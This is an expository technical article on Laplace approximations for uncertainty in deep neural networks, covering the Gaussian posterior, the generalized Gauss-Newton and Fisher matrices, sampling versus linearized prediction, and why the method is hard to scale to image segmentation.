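# Laplace approximations for uncertainty in deep networks, and why they are hard to apply to image segmentation

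## What is a Laplace approximation of a neural network?

A Laplace approximation of a neural network is a Gaussian (bell-shaped) probability distribution over the network's weights, centred on the weights that training found. It is narrower in directions where the training loss rises more sharply. The trained network gives a single answer for each input, but the Gaussian describes many networks that fit the training data about as well, and the answer is uncertain when their answers differ. The method is practical for many networks that assign one class to a whole image, but it is much harder to apply to image segmentation, where the network assigns a class to every pixel.

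### Weights, loss and two kinds of uncertainty

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (Arbel, Pitas and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard form as a stack of layers, each of which takes weighted sums of the previous layer's values and passes them through a simple nonlinear function. A classifier ends with one score per class, which the softmax function turns into probabilities that add up to one. A segmentation network does this at every pixel, so for a 512 × 512 pixel image it produces 262,144 sets of class probabilities. Tasks with an output for every pixel are called dense prediction.

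Training a network means adjusting its weights to lower a loss, a number that measures how badly the network fits its training examples. The usual loss for classification is the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct label, summed over the training set. The training algorithm repeatedly computes the slope of the loss with respect to every weight and moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

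The probabilities that a network outputs are not a full measure of its uncertainty, because they come from one setting of the weights and take no account of the other settings that the data would have allowed. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, give the usual division into aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data, such as a blurred tumour edge on a medical scan that two experts would trace differently, and more data of the same kind would not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty is ignorance about the right model, which more data would reduce. It arises, for example, when a scan comes from a type of machine that the training set never included.

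In *Transforming Neural-Net Output Levels to Probability Distributions* (1990), Denker and LeCun made much the same distinction, between the quality of the training data and its quantity. Even perfectly clean data leave the output uncertain if there are too few examples to determine the weights. Gillis and Trappenberg stress that the distinction is a modelling convention, and that the same variability can count as either kind depending on the model and its inputs. For example, the blurred edge may stop being ambiguous if the network also receives a second, sharper scan of the same patient. The Laplace approximation is used to estimate the epistemic part of the uncertainty.

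### From the loss to a Gaussian

Bayesian statistics treats the unknown weights, w, as having a probability distribution. The prior is that distribution before taking the data into account, and the posterior is the distribution afterwards. By Bayes' rule, the posterior is proportional to the prior times the likelihood, which is the probability of the observed labels given the weights.

Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues (2021), in *Laplace Redux*, show that ordinary training already uses both factors. The cross-entropy is minus the log of the likelihood. Most training also includes weight decay, a penalty of (λ/2)‖w‖² that discourages large weights, and this is minus the log of a Gaussian prior with mean zero and variance 1/λ, up to a constant. The number λ is the prior precision, precision being the inverse of variance. So the full training loss is

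L(w) = −Σ log p(yₙ | xₙ, w) + (λ/2)‖w‖²

where xₙ and yₙ are the n-th input and its label, and the posterior is proportional to exp(−L(w)). The weights with the lowest loss are therefore the most probable weights under the posterior. Their name is the maximum a posteriori or MAP estimate, written ŵ below.

The trained weights are the MAP estimate of the assumed model only if the λ in the approximation matches the weight decay used in training, a condition that *Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces* (2026) also states. This match is easy to get wrong because most software averages the loss over the examples instead of summing it. With 50,000 examples, a weight-decay setting of 0.0001 then corresponds to λ = 5.

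Knowing the posterior up to a constant is not enough to use it, because the constant is an integral over every possible setting of the weights, and nobody can compute that for a network of realistic size. The Laplace approximation gets round this by replacing L with a simpler function near ŵ. A second-order Taylor expansion gives

L(w) ≈ L(ŵ) + gᵀ(w − ŵ) + ½ (w − ŵ)ᵀ H (w − ŵ).

Here g is the gradient, the list of first derivatives of the loss at ŵ, and H is the Hessian, the matrix of its second derivatives. (The Jacobian is the matrix of first derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to its weights, with a row for each output and a column for each weight. Most substitutes for H that are practical to compute are built from it.) At a minimum of the loss, the gradient is zero, so its term vanishes, leaving a constant and a bowl-shaped quadratic term.

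Now put the bowl back into exp(−L(w)). The result is a constant times exp(−½ (w − ŵ)ᵀ H (w − ŵ)), which is exactly the shape of a Gaussian density with mean ŵ and inverse covariance H. A Gaussian's normalizing constant is known, so the intractable integral has gone. The approximate posterior is

p(w | data) ≈ N(ŵ, Σ), with Σ = H⁻¹.

The Gaussian is narrow in directions where the loss curves steeply, because small changes to the weights make the fit much worse, and wide in directions where the loss is nearly flat, because the data hardly constrain the weights. The prior limits how wide it can get, because the Hessian is the curvature of the data term plus λ on every diagonal entry. If λ = 1, the variance is 1/100 in a direction where the data contribute a curvature of 99. In a direction where the data contribute nothing, the variance is 1, the same as before training.

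That is the whole method for a model with a handful of parameters. But H has a row and a column for every weight, so for a real network it is far too large to store.

### A coin as a model with one weight

Suppose a coin lands heads 8 times in 10 tosses. Let the single weight w be the log-odds of heads, so that the probability of heads is p = 1/(1 + e⁻ʷ), and take a flat prior on w. The loss is −8 log p − 2 log(1 − p). Its first derivative with respect to w is 10p − 8, which is zero at p = 0.8, so the mode is ŵ = log 4 ≈ 1.39. The second derivative there is 10p(1 − p) = 10 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 1.6. The variance is the inverse of this, 0.625, so the standard deviation is 0.79. Taking 1.96 standard deviations either side of ŵ and converting back to probabilities gives a 95% range for p of 0.46 to 0.95, which just includes a fair coin.

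With 80 heads in 100 tosses, the mode stays the same. The curvature rises to 100 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 16, the variance falls to 0.0625, and the range for p shrinks to between 0.71 and 0.87. Each toss adds 0.16 to the precision, so precision grows in proportion to the number of independent observations. Copying the original ten results ten times would also give a curvature of 16, but the range for p would be much too narrow because the copies add no new information.

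For the coin, we can check the approximation against the exact posterior. For 10 tosses, the true variance of w is 0.78, and the Gaussian's variance is about 20% too small. The Gaussian also misses the posterior's skew towards high values, which puts the true mean at 1.59, some way above the mode. For 100 tosses, the Gaussian's variance is only 2% too small. Murray and Onken (2020) describe this behaviour in their course notes on the method. As data accumulate, the posterior becomes sharply peaked, so the Taylor expansion no longer has to be accurate far from the mode. They add the condition that the model has a fixed number of identifiable parameters, meaning parameters that enough data would determine.

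### The evidence

The same expansion yields an estimate of the missing constant. Its name is the evidence, or marginal likelihood: the probability of the data under the model as a whole, averaged over all the weights that the prior allows. For a model with D weights the Gaussian integral gives

Z ≈ exp(−L(ŵ)) · (2π)^(D/2) · (det Σ)^(1/2)

provided that L includes the prior's own normalizing constant. The first factor is the height of the peak and the other two are its volume. For the coin with 10 tosses, setting the flat prior's density to 1, the height is 0.8⁸ × 0.2² ≈ 0.0067 and the volume is √(2π × 0.625) ≈ 1.98. Their product is 0.0133, against an exact value of 1/72, or 0.0139.

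The volume factor makes the evidence useful for choosing between models. For example, an extra weight might have a prior standard deviation of 1 and a posterior standard deviation of 0.1. If its trained value is small compared with the prior's width, its volume factor multiplies the evidence by about 0.1, so adding the weight raises the evidence only if it makes the data more than about ten times as probable. The evidence therefore penalizes extra flexibility without separate validation data, and the same calculation can select the prior precision. The approximate evidence is less trustworthy for deep networks than for the coin, because *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) notes that the exact evidence cannot be computed for deep networks.

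*Self-Supervised Laplace Approximation for Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) points out that Bayesian statisticians use "Laplace approximation" to mean either the Gaussian or the estimate of Z. In work on network uncertainty, the term usually means the Gaussian.

### Origins

Pierre-Simon de Laplace introduced the underlying method in 1774, in a memoir on inferring unknown causes from observed outcomes, then called inverse probability. Stigler (1986), in *Laplace's 1774 Memoir on Inverse Probability*, describes the memoir as the first widely read treatment of the subject. One application was binomial estimation, the coin problem.

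More than two centuries later, Denker and LeCun (1990) applied the idea to a neural network that read handwritten digits. They expanded its loss to second order around a minimum, modelled the weights as a Gaussian, and used this to calculate an error bar for each output. To reduce computation, they used one curvature value per weight and ignored how weights vary together. They did not use Laplace's name. MacKay (1992), in *A Practical Bayesian Framework for Backpropagation Networks*, developed a fuller system that put error bars on both weights and outputs and used the evidence to penalize overly complex models automatically. Daxberger and colleagues credit MacKay with first proposing the approximation for neural networks, though Denker and LeCun had already used the Gaussian.

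### What the method assumes, and why it appeals

The derivation leans on three things, and deep networks strain all of them.

A Laplace approximation describes only one mode of a network's posterior, which has many. Swapping two hidden units along with their connections leaves the function unchanged, so every good solution has a huge number of exact copies. Leaving out these copies does no harm, because they all make the same predictions. But other solutions fit the training data equally well and make different predictions elsewhere, and a Gaussian around one solution doesn't include them. According to Gillis and Trappenberg's survey, the advantage of deep ensembles, which train several networks from scratch and compare their answers, is that they can capture several of these differing solutions.

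The approximation also assumes that the loss is quadratic over the whole region where the Gaussian has most of its probability mass. *Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces* states that the Gaussian form results from truncating the Taylor series and is not evidence that the true posterior is Gaussian. The usual argument that the posterior becomes narrow and close to Gaussian with enough data does not apply well to deep networks either. A deep network often has more weights than training examples, and many of those weights are not identifiable, so the posterior can stay wide in many directions however well the network fits.

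Finally, training must have converged. If it stopped early, the gradient term is not zero and dropping it is an error. If the fit to the 10-toss coin had stopped at w = 1, the approximation would have been a Gaussian with mean 1 and variance 0.51, which is centered in the wrong place and too narrow.

The Laplace approximation is nevertheless convenient, because the Gaussian is centred on the weights of an already trained network and only the curvature remains to be computed. The method needs no retraining or change to the architecture, so it works even on a network downloaded from elsewhere. *Walking on the Fiber* (2025) lists this among its main advantages. By contrast, a deep ensemble multiplies the training computation by the number of its members, and variational inference, which learns a distribution over the weights during training, typically doubles the number of parameters to learn.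 Daxberger and colleagues argued in 2021 that researchers had neglected the Laplace approximation largely because of misconceptions about its computational demands and quality, and they released a software library for it. A more recent package, *laplax* (2025), supports a different programming framework and is motivated by the same two benefits, which are uncertainty estimates that take little computation after training and model selection through the evidence.

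### Measures of uncertainty

Whether the resulting uncertainties are any good is an empirical matter, and researchers mostly judge it by three scores.

Negative log-likelihood is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true label, averaged over the test cases. A test case scores 0.11 if the model gave the true label a probability of 0.9, and 2.30 if it gave it 0.1, so confident mistakes raise the average a lot.

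Expected calibration error measures how closely a model's stated probabilities match observed frequencies. It is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of predictions with similar confidence, weighted by group size. Suppose a model labels 100 pixels with 90% confidence and gets 80 right, and labels another 100 with 60% confidence and gets 60 right. The gaps are 0.10 and 0, so the error is 0.05. A model with a low error is not necessarily useful. If 95% of all pixels are background, a model that labels every pixel as background with 95% confidence has an error of zero.

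AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well an uncertainty score separates two groups, such as wrong and right predictions, or out-of-distribution inputs (kinds not found in the training data) and familiar ones. It is the probability that a random member of the group that should be uncertain scores higher than a random member of the other group. For example, if two unfamiliar images score 0.9 and 0.4 and two familiar ones score 0.5 and 0.1, the unfamiliar image scores higher in three of the four possible pairings, so the AUROC is 0.75. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means perfect separation. AUROC depends only on how the scores are ranked, so halving every score would not change it.

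## Why can the exact Hessian not be used?

The exact Hessian is too large to store for all but the smallest networks. Even when it fits in memory, it usually has negative eigenvalues, so its inverse is not a valid covariance matrix. Practitioners usually replace it with the generalized Gauss-Newton matrix (GGN), which keeps only the part of the Hessian that cannot have negative eigenvalues. But the GGN is just as large. In a network with far more weights than data, it is also zero in most directions, so the prior alone sets the variance in those directions.

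### Size

A network with P weights has a Hessian with P² entries, and inverting it takes about P³ arithmetic operations. The standard U-Net, a convolutional network widely used to segment medical images, has about 31 million weights. Its Hessian has 9.6 × 10¹⁴ entries, which take up 3.8 petabytes at 32 bits each. The matrix is symmetric, so storing half of it is enough, but that still takes an impractical 1.9 petabytes. Inverting the Hessian would take about 3 × 10²² operations, or more than nine years on a processor that sustains 10¹⁴ operations per second.

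*Supplementary to Laplacian Segmentation Networks Improve Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* describes a smaller U-Net, with 8 to 128 feature maps per level instead of the standard 64 to 1,024. The number of weights in a convolution is proportional to the number of input maps times the number of output maps, so this cuts the total about 64-fold, to roughly half a million. Even for this smaller network, the Hessian takes up a terabyte. The same processor could invert it in only about 20 minutes, so the main obstacle at this scale is memory.

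Computing the full Hessian is also slow. Software can multiply the Hessian by a vector without forming the matrix, using a small multiple of the computation that a gradient takes. Multiplying by a vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere gives one column, so the whole matrix takes one product per weight, each over the entire training set. Sagun, Evci and colleagues (2017), in *Empirical Analysis of the Hessian of Over-Parametrized Neural Networks*, used these products to compute exact Hessians, but one of their example networks had only about 5,000 weights, and its Hessian fits in 100 megabytes. *Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces* (2026) still describes computing and inverting the matrix as intractable for neural networks.

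### Negative eigenvalues

Each eigenvalue of the Hessian is the curvature of the loss along one direction in weight space, and its reciprocal is the Laplace approximation's variance in that direction. A curvature of −0.01 would therefore give a variance of −100, but a variance cannot be negative. The supposed density, exp(−½ (w − ŵ)ᵀ H (w − ŵ)), would grow without limit as the weights move away from ŵ in that direction, so no constant could normalize it.

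A minimum has no negative curvature, so a negative eigenvalue of the Hessian means that training did not stop at one. Sagun and colleagues found negative eigenvalues in every spectrum they examined closely. They trained small networks on 1,000 images of handwritten digits, well past the point where the loss had stopped falling noticeably, and some eigenvalues were still negative, though orders of magnitude smaller than the largest positive ones. The proportion of negative eigenvalues stayed about the same when they added hidden units.

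Training can stall at such points because gradient descent moves away from them slowly when the curvature is only slightly negative. With a step size of 0.1 and a curvature of −0.0001, a small displacement along the downhill direction takes about 100,000 steps to grow by a factor of 2.7. Most people stop training long before that because neither the loss nor the test accuracy is visibly improving.

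The prior adds λ to every eigenvalue of the data term's Hessian. This makes them all positive only if the negative ones are smaller in magnitude than λ, so it isn't enough for them to be small compared with the largest eigenvalue. With a weight decay of 0.0001 on the averaged loss, any eigenvalue of the averaged data term below −0.0001 leaves a negative sum. An eigenvalue of −0.000099 leaves a positive sum, but the variance in that direction is then 100 times the prior's, as if the data had made the weights much less certain.

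The exact spectra are old and come from tiny networks, but *Reducing Memorisation in Generative Models via Riemannian Bayesian Inference* (2026) still describes the Hessian of a deep network as generally indefinite, meaning that it has both positive and negative eigenvalues. *Laplace Approximation for Bayesian Tensor Network Kernel Machines* (2026) handles this in a different type of model by discarding the problematic eigenvalues, using a threshold chosen by cross-validation. Raising λ instead would also have changed the MAP estimate. For neural networks, the more common choice is the GGN.

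### The generalized Gauss-Newton matrix

The loss depends on the weights only through the network's outputs, so the chain rule splits its second derivatives into two terms. For one training example with C outputs f₁ to f_C, the Hessian of the data term is

JᵀAJ + Σ_c r_c ∇²f_c

where J is the Jacobian. The matrix A holds the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs, and r_c is its first derivative with respect to output c. For squared error, r_c is the prediction minus the target. For cross-entropy, it is the predicted probability of class c, minus 1 if c is the correct class. The GGN is the first term, summed over the training set. The second, the residual term, contains all the curvature of the network itself.

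A network with two weights shows how the exact Hessian can have a negative eigenvalue. Let its output be the product ab, as if a and b were in successive layers, with a target of 1 and a loss of ½(ab − 1)². If training stops at a = b = 1.1, the output is 1.21 and the residual is 0.21. The Jacobian is (1.1, 1.1), so every entry of the generalized Gauss-Newton (GGN) matrix is 1.21, and its eigenvalues are 2.42 and 0. The exact Hessian also includes a residual term, which adds 0.21 to the two off-diagonal entries and changes the eigenvalues to 2.63 and −0.21. The negative eigenvalue corresponds to raising one weight and lowering the other by the same amount, which brings the product closer to the target and so reduces the loss.

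If the loss is convex in the outputs, the GGN has no negative eigenvalues. Its curvature along any direction v is vᵀJᵀAJv = uᵀAu, where u = Jv, and convexity means this is never negative. For softmax with cross-entropy, uᵀAu is the variance of a quantity that takes the value u_c with the predicted probability of class c. All negative curvature in the data term therefore comes from the residual term, as Sagun and colleagues point out. The GGN can still have eigenvalues of zero, but adding any positive λ makes the total invertible.

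Dropping that term changes nothing if the outputs are linear in the weights, because ∇²f_c is then zero. *The limited-memory recursive variational Gaussian approximation (L-RVGA)* (2023) shows this for generalized linear models, such as logistic regression, and Daxberger and colleagues note that it also holds for a Laplace approximation over the last layer only. A network with ReLU activations (which replace negative values with zero) is piecewise linear in the weights of any one layer, so its residual term only involves pairs of weights from different layers, as in the two-weight example.

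The GGN is also close to the Hessian when the network fits the data well. Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019), in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, bound the difference between the two by the total size of the residuals, so the GGN equals the Hessian when the fit is perfect. *How noise affects the Hessian spectrum in overparameterized neural networks* (2019) reports a linear relationship between the training loss and the sum of the Hessian's negative eigenvalues, which is consistent with this.

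This argument is weaker for classifiers, because the GGN shrinks as well. Take a two-class problem where the network gives the correct class a probability p. The residual has size 1 − p, and the corresponding entry of A is p(1 − p). At p = 0.99 these are 0.01 and 0.0099. Both terms shrink at about the same rate as the fit improves, so the error from dropping the residual term can be small in absolute terms without being small relative to the GGN. Another argument, from Sagun and colleagues, is that the residual term averages out across examples if the residuals are uncorrelated with the second derivatives of the outputs. The negative eigenvalues they measured were small, which suggests that the residual term was small in their networks.

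Even where the exact Hessian would have worked, the GGN can also give a different answer. When the two-weight network is fully trained with a prior of λ = 0.1, the product of its weights settles at 0.9. In the direction that raises one weight and lowers the other, the full curvature is 0.2, with 0.1 from the prior and 0.1 from the residual term. The GGN omits the residual term, so it gives a variance of 10 instead of 5.

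### Fisher and empirical Fisher

Many papers on Laplace approximations refer to the Fisher information matrix instead of the GGN. It is

F = Σₙ E[∇log p(y | xₙ, w) ∇log p(y | xₙ, w)ᵀ]

where the expectation is over labels y drawn from the network's own predicted probabilities, not over the labels in the dataset. The Fisher equals the GGN whenever A doesn't depend on the label. *Low Rank Based Subspace Inference for the Laplace Approximation* (2025) gives squared error and cross-entropy as examples, which covers most regression and classification.

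The *empirical* Fisher is a different matrix that uses the recorded labels instead. Consider one pixel with two possible classes, where the network gives the correct class a probability of p = 0.99. The squared derivative of the log probability, with respect to the difference between the two class scores, is 0.01² = 0.0001 for the correct label and 0.99² = 0.9801 for the wrong one. The Fisher weights these values by the predicted probabilities and adds them, which gives 0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.9801 = 0.0099, the same as p(1 − p). The empirical Fisher includes only the value for the recorded label, 0.0001, which is too small by a factor of 99.

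Over many pixels, the empirical Fisher and the Fisher could still agree. If the network were right about exactly 99% of the pixels to which it gives a 99% probability, the remaining 1% would contribute 0.9801 each, and the average would be 0.0099, the same as the Fisher. This is why the empirical Fisher is commonly claimed to approach the Fisher near a minimum. Kunstner and colleagues show that the claim requires a model that can represent the true distribution and enough data to recover it. Large networks often fit nearly all their training labels, so the rare mistakes that would contribute most of the average are missing, and the empirical Fisher goes towards zero. In a Laplace approximation, that would make the weights look much less certain than they should.

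Kunstner and colleagues also built logistic regression examples in which the empirical Fisher was badly wrong even at the minimum and with plenty of data. The misspecified models in those examples classified at least 85% of cases correctly, against 73% for the well-specified one, so good accuracy does not guarantee that the empirical Fisher is reliable. The empirical Fisher also has little computational advantage, since drawing one label per example from the network's predictions gives an unbiased estimate of the true Fisher with the same amount of computation.

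(The names are a trap. Some statisticians use "empirical Fisher" for the matrix called the Fisher here, because it uses the observed inputs.)

### Directions that the data leave flat

The GGN's data term is a sum of one matrix JᵀAJ per training example, and each has rank at most C, the number of outputs. With N examples, the sum has rank at most NC, so at least P − NC of its eigenvalues are zero. For example, if a network with 10 million weights is trained on 50,000 images with 10 classes, NC is 500,000, and the data term has zero curvature in at least 9.5 million directions, or 95% of the total.

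The count is only an upper limit, and real data can leave many more directions flat or nearly flat. *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning* (2016) reports that the Hessian of a small digit classifier was "extremely singular" after training on 1,000 images, and that extra hidden units added to this. With 10 hidden units, the network has only 7,960 weights, fewer than the 10,000 that the count allows. Part of the reason is that pixels near the edge of these images are nearly always black, so the weights attached to them have no effect. Sagun and colleagues also trained networks on artificial data with 2 to 50 clusters, one per class, and found that the number of large eigenvalues generally matched the number of classes.

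For segmentation, counting outputs does not show that the curvature matrix has low rank. A thousand 512 × 512 images with two classes have about 524 million outputs, far more than the 31 million weights of a standard U-Net. But neighbouring pixels are so alike that their Jacobians probably are too, so the curvature may still be concentrated in relatively few directions.

The variance in a flat direction stays at the prior's 1/λ, so halving λ from 1 to 0.5 doubles the variance in all 9.5 million flat directions of the example above. In a direction where the data contribute a curvature of 99, the same change raises the variance by only 0.5%. Small weight changes in the flat directions don't affect the outputs on the training data, but changes in these directions can have a large effect on the output for a new input. The uncertainty of a prediction that depends on them is then determined mostly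 by λ.

The weight decay used in training fixes λ in principle, but people usually choose it for how well the network trains, and the resulting λ can give poor uncertainties. *Riemannian Laplace approximations for Bayesian neural networks* (Bergamin, Moreno-Muñoz and colleagues, 2023) describes retuning λ after training as crucial in practice but without theoretical justification.

A poor choice can worsen predictions even on the training data, because moving the weights in a direction that is flat in the GGN leaves the output nearly unchanged only when the move is small. In the two-weight network with λ = 0.1, the GGN gives a standard deviation of about 3.2 in the direction that raises one weight and lowers the other. Moving the weights by one standard deviation in this direction changes the output from 0.9 to −4.1, although the target is 1.

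## How does a distribution over weights become a prediction?

There are two common ways to turn the Gaussian over weights into a prediction. One is to draw many weight vectors from it, run the network with each and average the results. The other is to replace the network with its first-order expansion around the trained weights, which makes the distribution over outputs Gaussian too. Sampling often predicts far worse than the trained network, while the linearized network usually predicts about as well as the trained one. Both methods depend heavily on the prior precision λ.

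### Sampling and linearizing

The ideal prediction for a new input x averages the network's predictions over every possible setting of the weights, in proportion to each setting's posterior probability. Nobody can compute this average exactly for a deep network, but sampling approximates it by drawing a few dozen weight vectors from N(ŵ, Σ) and averaging their predictions. For a classifier, the predictions to average are the class probabilities, not the scores that go into the softmax.

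Linearized prediction uses

f_lin(x, w) = f(x, ŵ) + J(x)(w − ŵ)

where J(x) is the Jacobian at the new input. A linear function of a Gaussian variable is also Gaussian, so the outputs have the distribution

N(f(x, ŵ), J(x) Σ J(x)ᵀ).

The mean is the trained network's output. The covariance matrix has one row and one column per output, so it is small for a network that labels whole images and very large for one that labels every pixel. In regression, adding the noise variance to the covariance matrix completes the prediction. The expansion is linear only in the weights, so the function can still depend on x in a complicated way. Bergamin and colleagues trace the idea to MacKay's 1992 doctoral thesis.

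Linearizing the network and sampling its weights can give very different predictions. For the two-weight network from the previous section, with output ab, a target of 1 and λ = 0.1, linearizing gives an output with mean 0.9 and standard deviation 0.97, which is reasonable after one noisy observation. Sampling gives a mean of −3.8 and a standard deviation of 7.1.

With 100 observations of the same target, the linearized standard deviation falls to 0.10, but the sampled outputs still average −4.0. The large variance in the direction that raises one weight and lowers the other comes from the prior, and more observations of this kind don't reduce it.

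### Why sampling underfits

This failure is usually called underfitting, because the averaged prediction fits even the training data badly. The Gaussian takes its shape from the curvature of the loss at a single point and is symmetric around that point. If the loss rises faster away from that point than the curvature predicts, the Gaussian puts too much probability on weights that are very unlikely under the true posterior.

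*Improving predictions of Bayesian neural nets via local linearization* (Immer, Korzepa and Bauer, 2020) gives an example with two weights, w and b. The model has to separate points on the left of a line from points on the right, and its score is 5 tanh(wx + b). Immer and colleagues drew 100,000 samples from the true posterior with a slow but accurate method, and nearly all had a positive slope w. The Laplace approximation also gave probability to negative slopes, which put the two classes the wrong way round. At those slopes, the linearized model extrapolated its behaviour near ŵ instead of reversing the classes, and its average prediction was close to the one from the accurate method.

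Linearizing doesn't correct the Gaussian itself. An example from Bergamin and colleagues shows this, using logistic regression on two classes that a straight line can separate. Logistic regression is already linear in its weights, so linearizing it changes nothing. The Gaussian still put much of its mass where the true posterior was close to zero, and weights sampled from there gave a poor classifier.

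### The case for linearizing

According to Immer and colleagues, using the GGN already linearizes the network. The residual term that the GGN leaves out is zero if the network is linear in its weights or if it fits every training label perfectly. They consider a perfect fit neither realistic nor desirable. The GGN at ŵ is the exact Hessian of the linearized network's data term, so the resulting Gaussian describes which weights are plausible for the linearized network, but sampling puts those weights into the original network.

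This is a good reason to linearize, but it can't fully explain underfitting. In the two-weight network, the sampled outputs still average −1.3 when the exact Hessian replaces the GGN.

Their largest experiments compared the two routes on image classifiers, using the same Gaussian for both. They approximated its curvature with KFAC, which stores two small matrices per layer, and chose λ separately for each method. The results below are for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The last column shows how well the uncertainty separates these photographs from pictures of house numbers.

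| Prediction method | Accuracy | Negative log-likelihood | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained network alone | 80.9% | 0.605 | 0.066 | 0.792 |
| Sampling | 21.7% | 2.114 | 0.095 | 0.689 |
| Sampling from a narrowed Gaussian | 80.8% | 0.588 | 0.052 | 0.783 |
| Linearized | 81.4% | 0.601 | 0.084 | 0.843 |
| Linearized, as a Gaussian process | 81.0% | 0.555 | 0.017 | 0.820 |

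Sampling was about 20% accurate, compared with 10% for guessing. Linearizing restored the accuracy and was the best at detecting unfamiliar images, but its calibration was worse than the trained network's.

The narrowed Gaussian comes from Ritter, Botev and Barber, who sampled successfully in 2018. They added √λ to the diagonal of each of KFAC's two matrices, instead of adding λ to their product. The new product has extra positive terms, which raise the precision and pull the samples towards ŵ. On CIFAR-10 this gave slightly better likelihood and calibration than linearizing with KFAC. But its AUROC was no better than the trained network's, so it lost the main benefit of having a distribution over weights.

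The Gaussian process in the last row is the same linearized model in another form. It uses the covariances between outputs at different inputs, so the matrix to invert grows with the number of training images instead of the number of weights. To keep the computation manageable, Immer and colleagues used only 3,200 of the images. They attribute its much better calibration to keeping the covariances between weights that KFAC discards. If they are right, the linearized KFAC version is poorly calibrated because of its simplified curvature, not because of the linearization.

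Linearizing gave a better likelihood than sampling on all eight small tabular datasets, but it beat the trained network on only three. On one set of handwritten digits, the negative log-likelihood was 0.094 for the trained network, 0.250 for the linearized one and 0.875 for sampling. Because the linearized model has a convex loss, the Gaussian can be fitted further after the Laplace step. This reduced the linearized model's negative log-likelihood from 0.250 to 0.150, but it requires keeping the Jacobians of all the training data in memory, which is impractical for large networks.

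### Different weights, same function

Oddly, a second approximation undoes the damage of the first. *Reparameterization invariance in approximate Bayesian inference* (Roy, Miani and colleagues, 2024) attributes this to many different weight settings giving the same function.

Their example is a network with the output w₁ ReLU(w₂x). Multiplying w₂ by any positive factor and dividing w₁ by the same factor leaves the output unchanged for every x, so the weights that give one particular function lie along a curve. At the trained weights, the GGN is flat in the direction of the curve, so the Gaussian is wide in that direction. But the Gaussian stretches along a straight line and the curve bends away from that line, so samples far from the trained weights give other functions. The same thing went wrong in the earlier network with weights a and b, where the output stays the same only if the product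 ab does.

The weights that give the same outputs on the training data form a curved surface for the real network but a flat one for the linearized network. Each sample is ŵ plus a part in the flat directions of the GGN and a part in the remaining directions. The flat part doesn't change the linearized network's outputs at the training inputs, but it does change the real network's outputs there unless it is very small.

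In a large network, the flat part is large. With λ = 1 and the 9.5 million flat directions in the previous section's example, a typical sample is about √9,500,000 ≈ 3,100 units from ŵ. A first-order expansion gives little information about how the real network behaves that far away.

If this account is right, sampling should underfit less when fewer directions are flat. Roy and colleagues tested this by adding training data while keeping the number of weights fixed, to reduce the number of flat directions, and the underfitting did lessen. But more data also changes the trained weights, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of flat directions. The account would also explain why approximations that cover only some of the weights often predict well, since they sample along fewer flat directions.

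They propose Laplace diffusion, which replaces the single jump from ŵ to a sample with a series of small random steps. It recomputes the GGN after each step and moves only in directions that are not flat at that point, so the path can follow the bends. Linearized Laplace corresponds to taking one step. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, a network with 44,000 weights was 14.6% accurate with sampling, 92.6% with linearizing and 98.7% with diffusion. The AUROC for telling digits from pictures of clothing was 0.500, 0.758 and 0.909 respectively. All three methods used the same λ, so some of diffusion's lead over linearizing might disappear if each method used its own λ.

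Diffusion multiplies the sampling time by a constant factor, but a bigger obstacle is that it needs products with the full GGN. Roy and colleagues warn that the diagonal and block-diagonal substitutes used in most Laplace approximations do not have the same flat directions as the full matrix, so the theory does not cover them.

### Following the loss surface

Bergamin and colleagues also bend the path of each sample, but they use the training loss to do it. Their Riemannian Laplace approximation treats the loss as a landscape, with the weights as horizontal coordinates and the loss as height. It draws a vector v from the ordinary Gaussian, centred on zero, and uses it as a starting velocity. From ŵ it then follows a geodesic, the equivalent of a straight line on a curved surface, for one unit of time. If the landscape is level, it arrives at ŵ + v, the same as an ordinary sample. Otherwise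 the path c(t) accelerates according to

c″ = −∇L · (c′ᵀ H c′) / (1 + ‖∇L‖²)

where the loss gradient ∇L and the Hessian H are those at the current point. When the loss is curving upwards along the direction of travel, the acceleration points downhill, so the path turns away from weights that fit badly.

They tested the method on a small convolutional network trained on 5,000 MNIST images. With λ tuned, its accuracy was 96.7%, against 95.0% for the trained network, 94.9% for linearizing and 88.7% for sampling. Its negative log-likelihood was 0.115, against 0.167 for the trained network and 0.204 for linearizing. Its calibration error was worse, at 2.5% against the trained network's 1.1%. The method was also much less sensitive to λ than sampling was. Without tuning, its accuracy was 96.2%, while sampling fell to 8.1%, worse than guessing.

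The drawback is the amount of computation, because each sample requires solving a differential equation, and every step of the solver needs a gradient and a Hessian-vector product over the training set. The number of steps also grows with the number of weights. Using a random 1,000 images per sample reduces the computation, but it raised the negative log-likelihood to 0.170, no better than the trained network's. The network tested had only four channels in each of its two convolutional layers, so the method looks impractical for a segmentation network with millions of weights.

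### From scores to probabilities

Linearizing gives a Gaussian over the network's scores, but a classifier has to output probabilities. With two classes, a single score z (the logit) is enough, and the probability is σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Its average over a Gaussian with mean μ and variance s² has no closed form. The probit approximation replaces σ with a rescaled Gaussian cumulative distribution function, for which the integral is known, and this leads to

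p ≈ σ(μ / √(1 + πs²/8)).

Suppose the logit is 2. The trained network alone gives a probability of σ(2) = 0.88. If the logit's variance is 4, dividing the logit by √(1 + π/2) ≈ 1.60 shrinks it to 1.25, and the probability becomes 0.78. Numerical integration gives 0.775, so the approximation is accurate here. A larger variance pulls the probability closer to 0.5 but never past it, so with two classes the predicted label stays the same.

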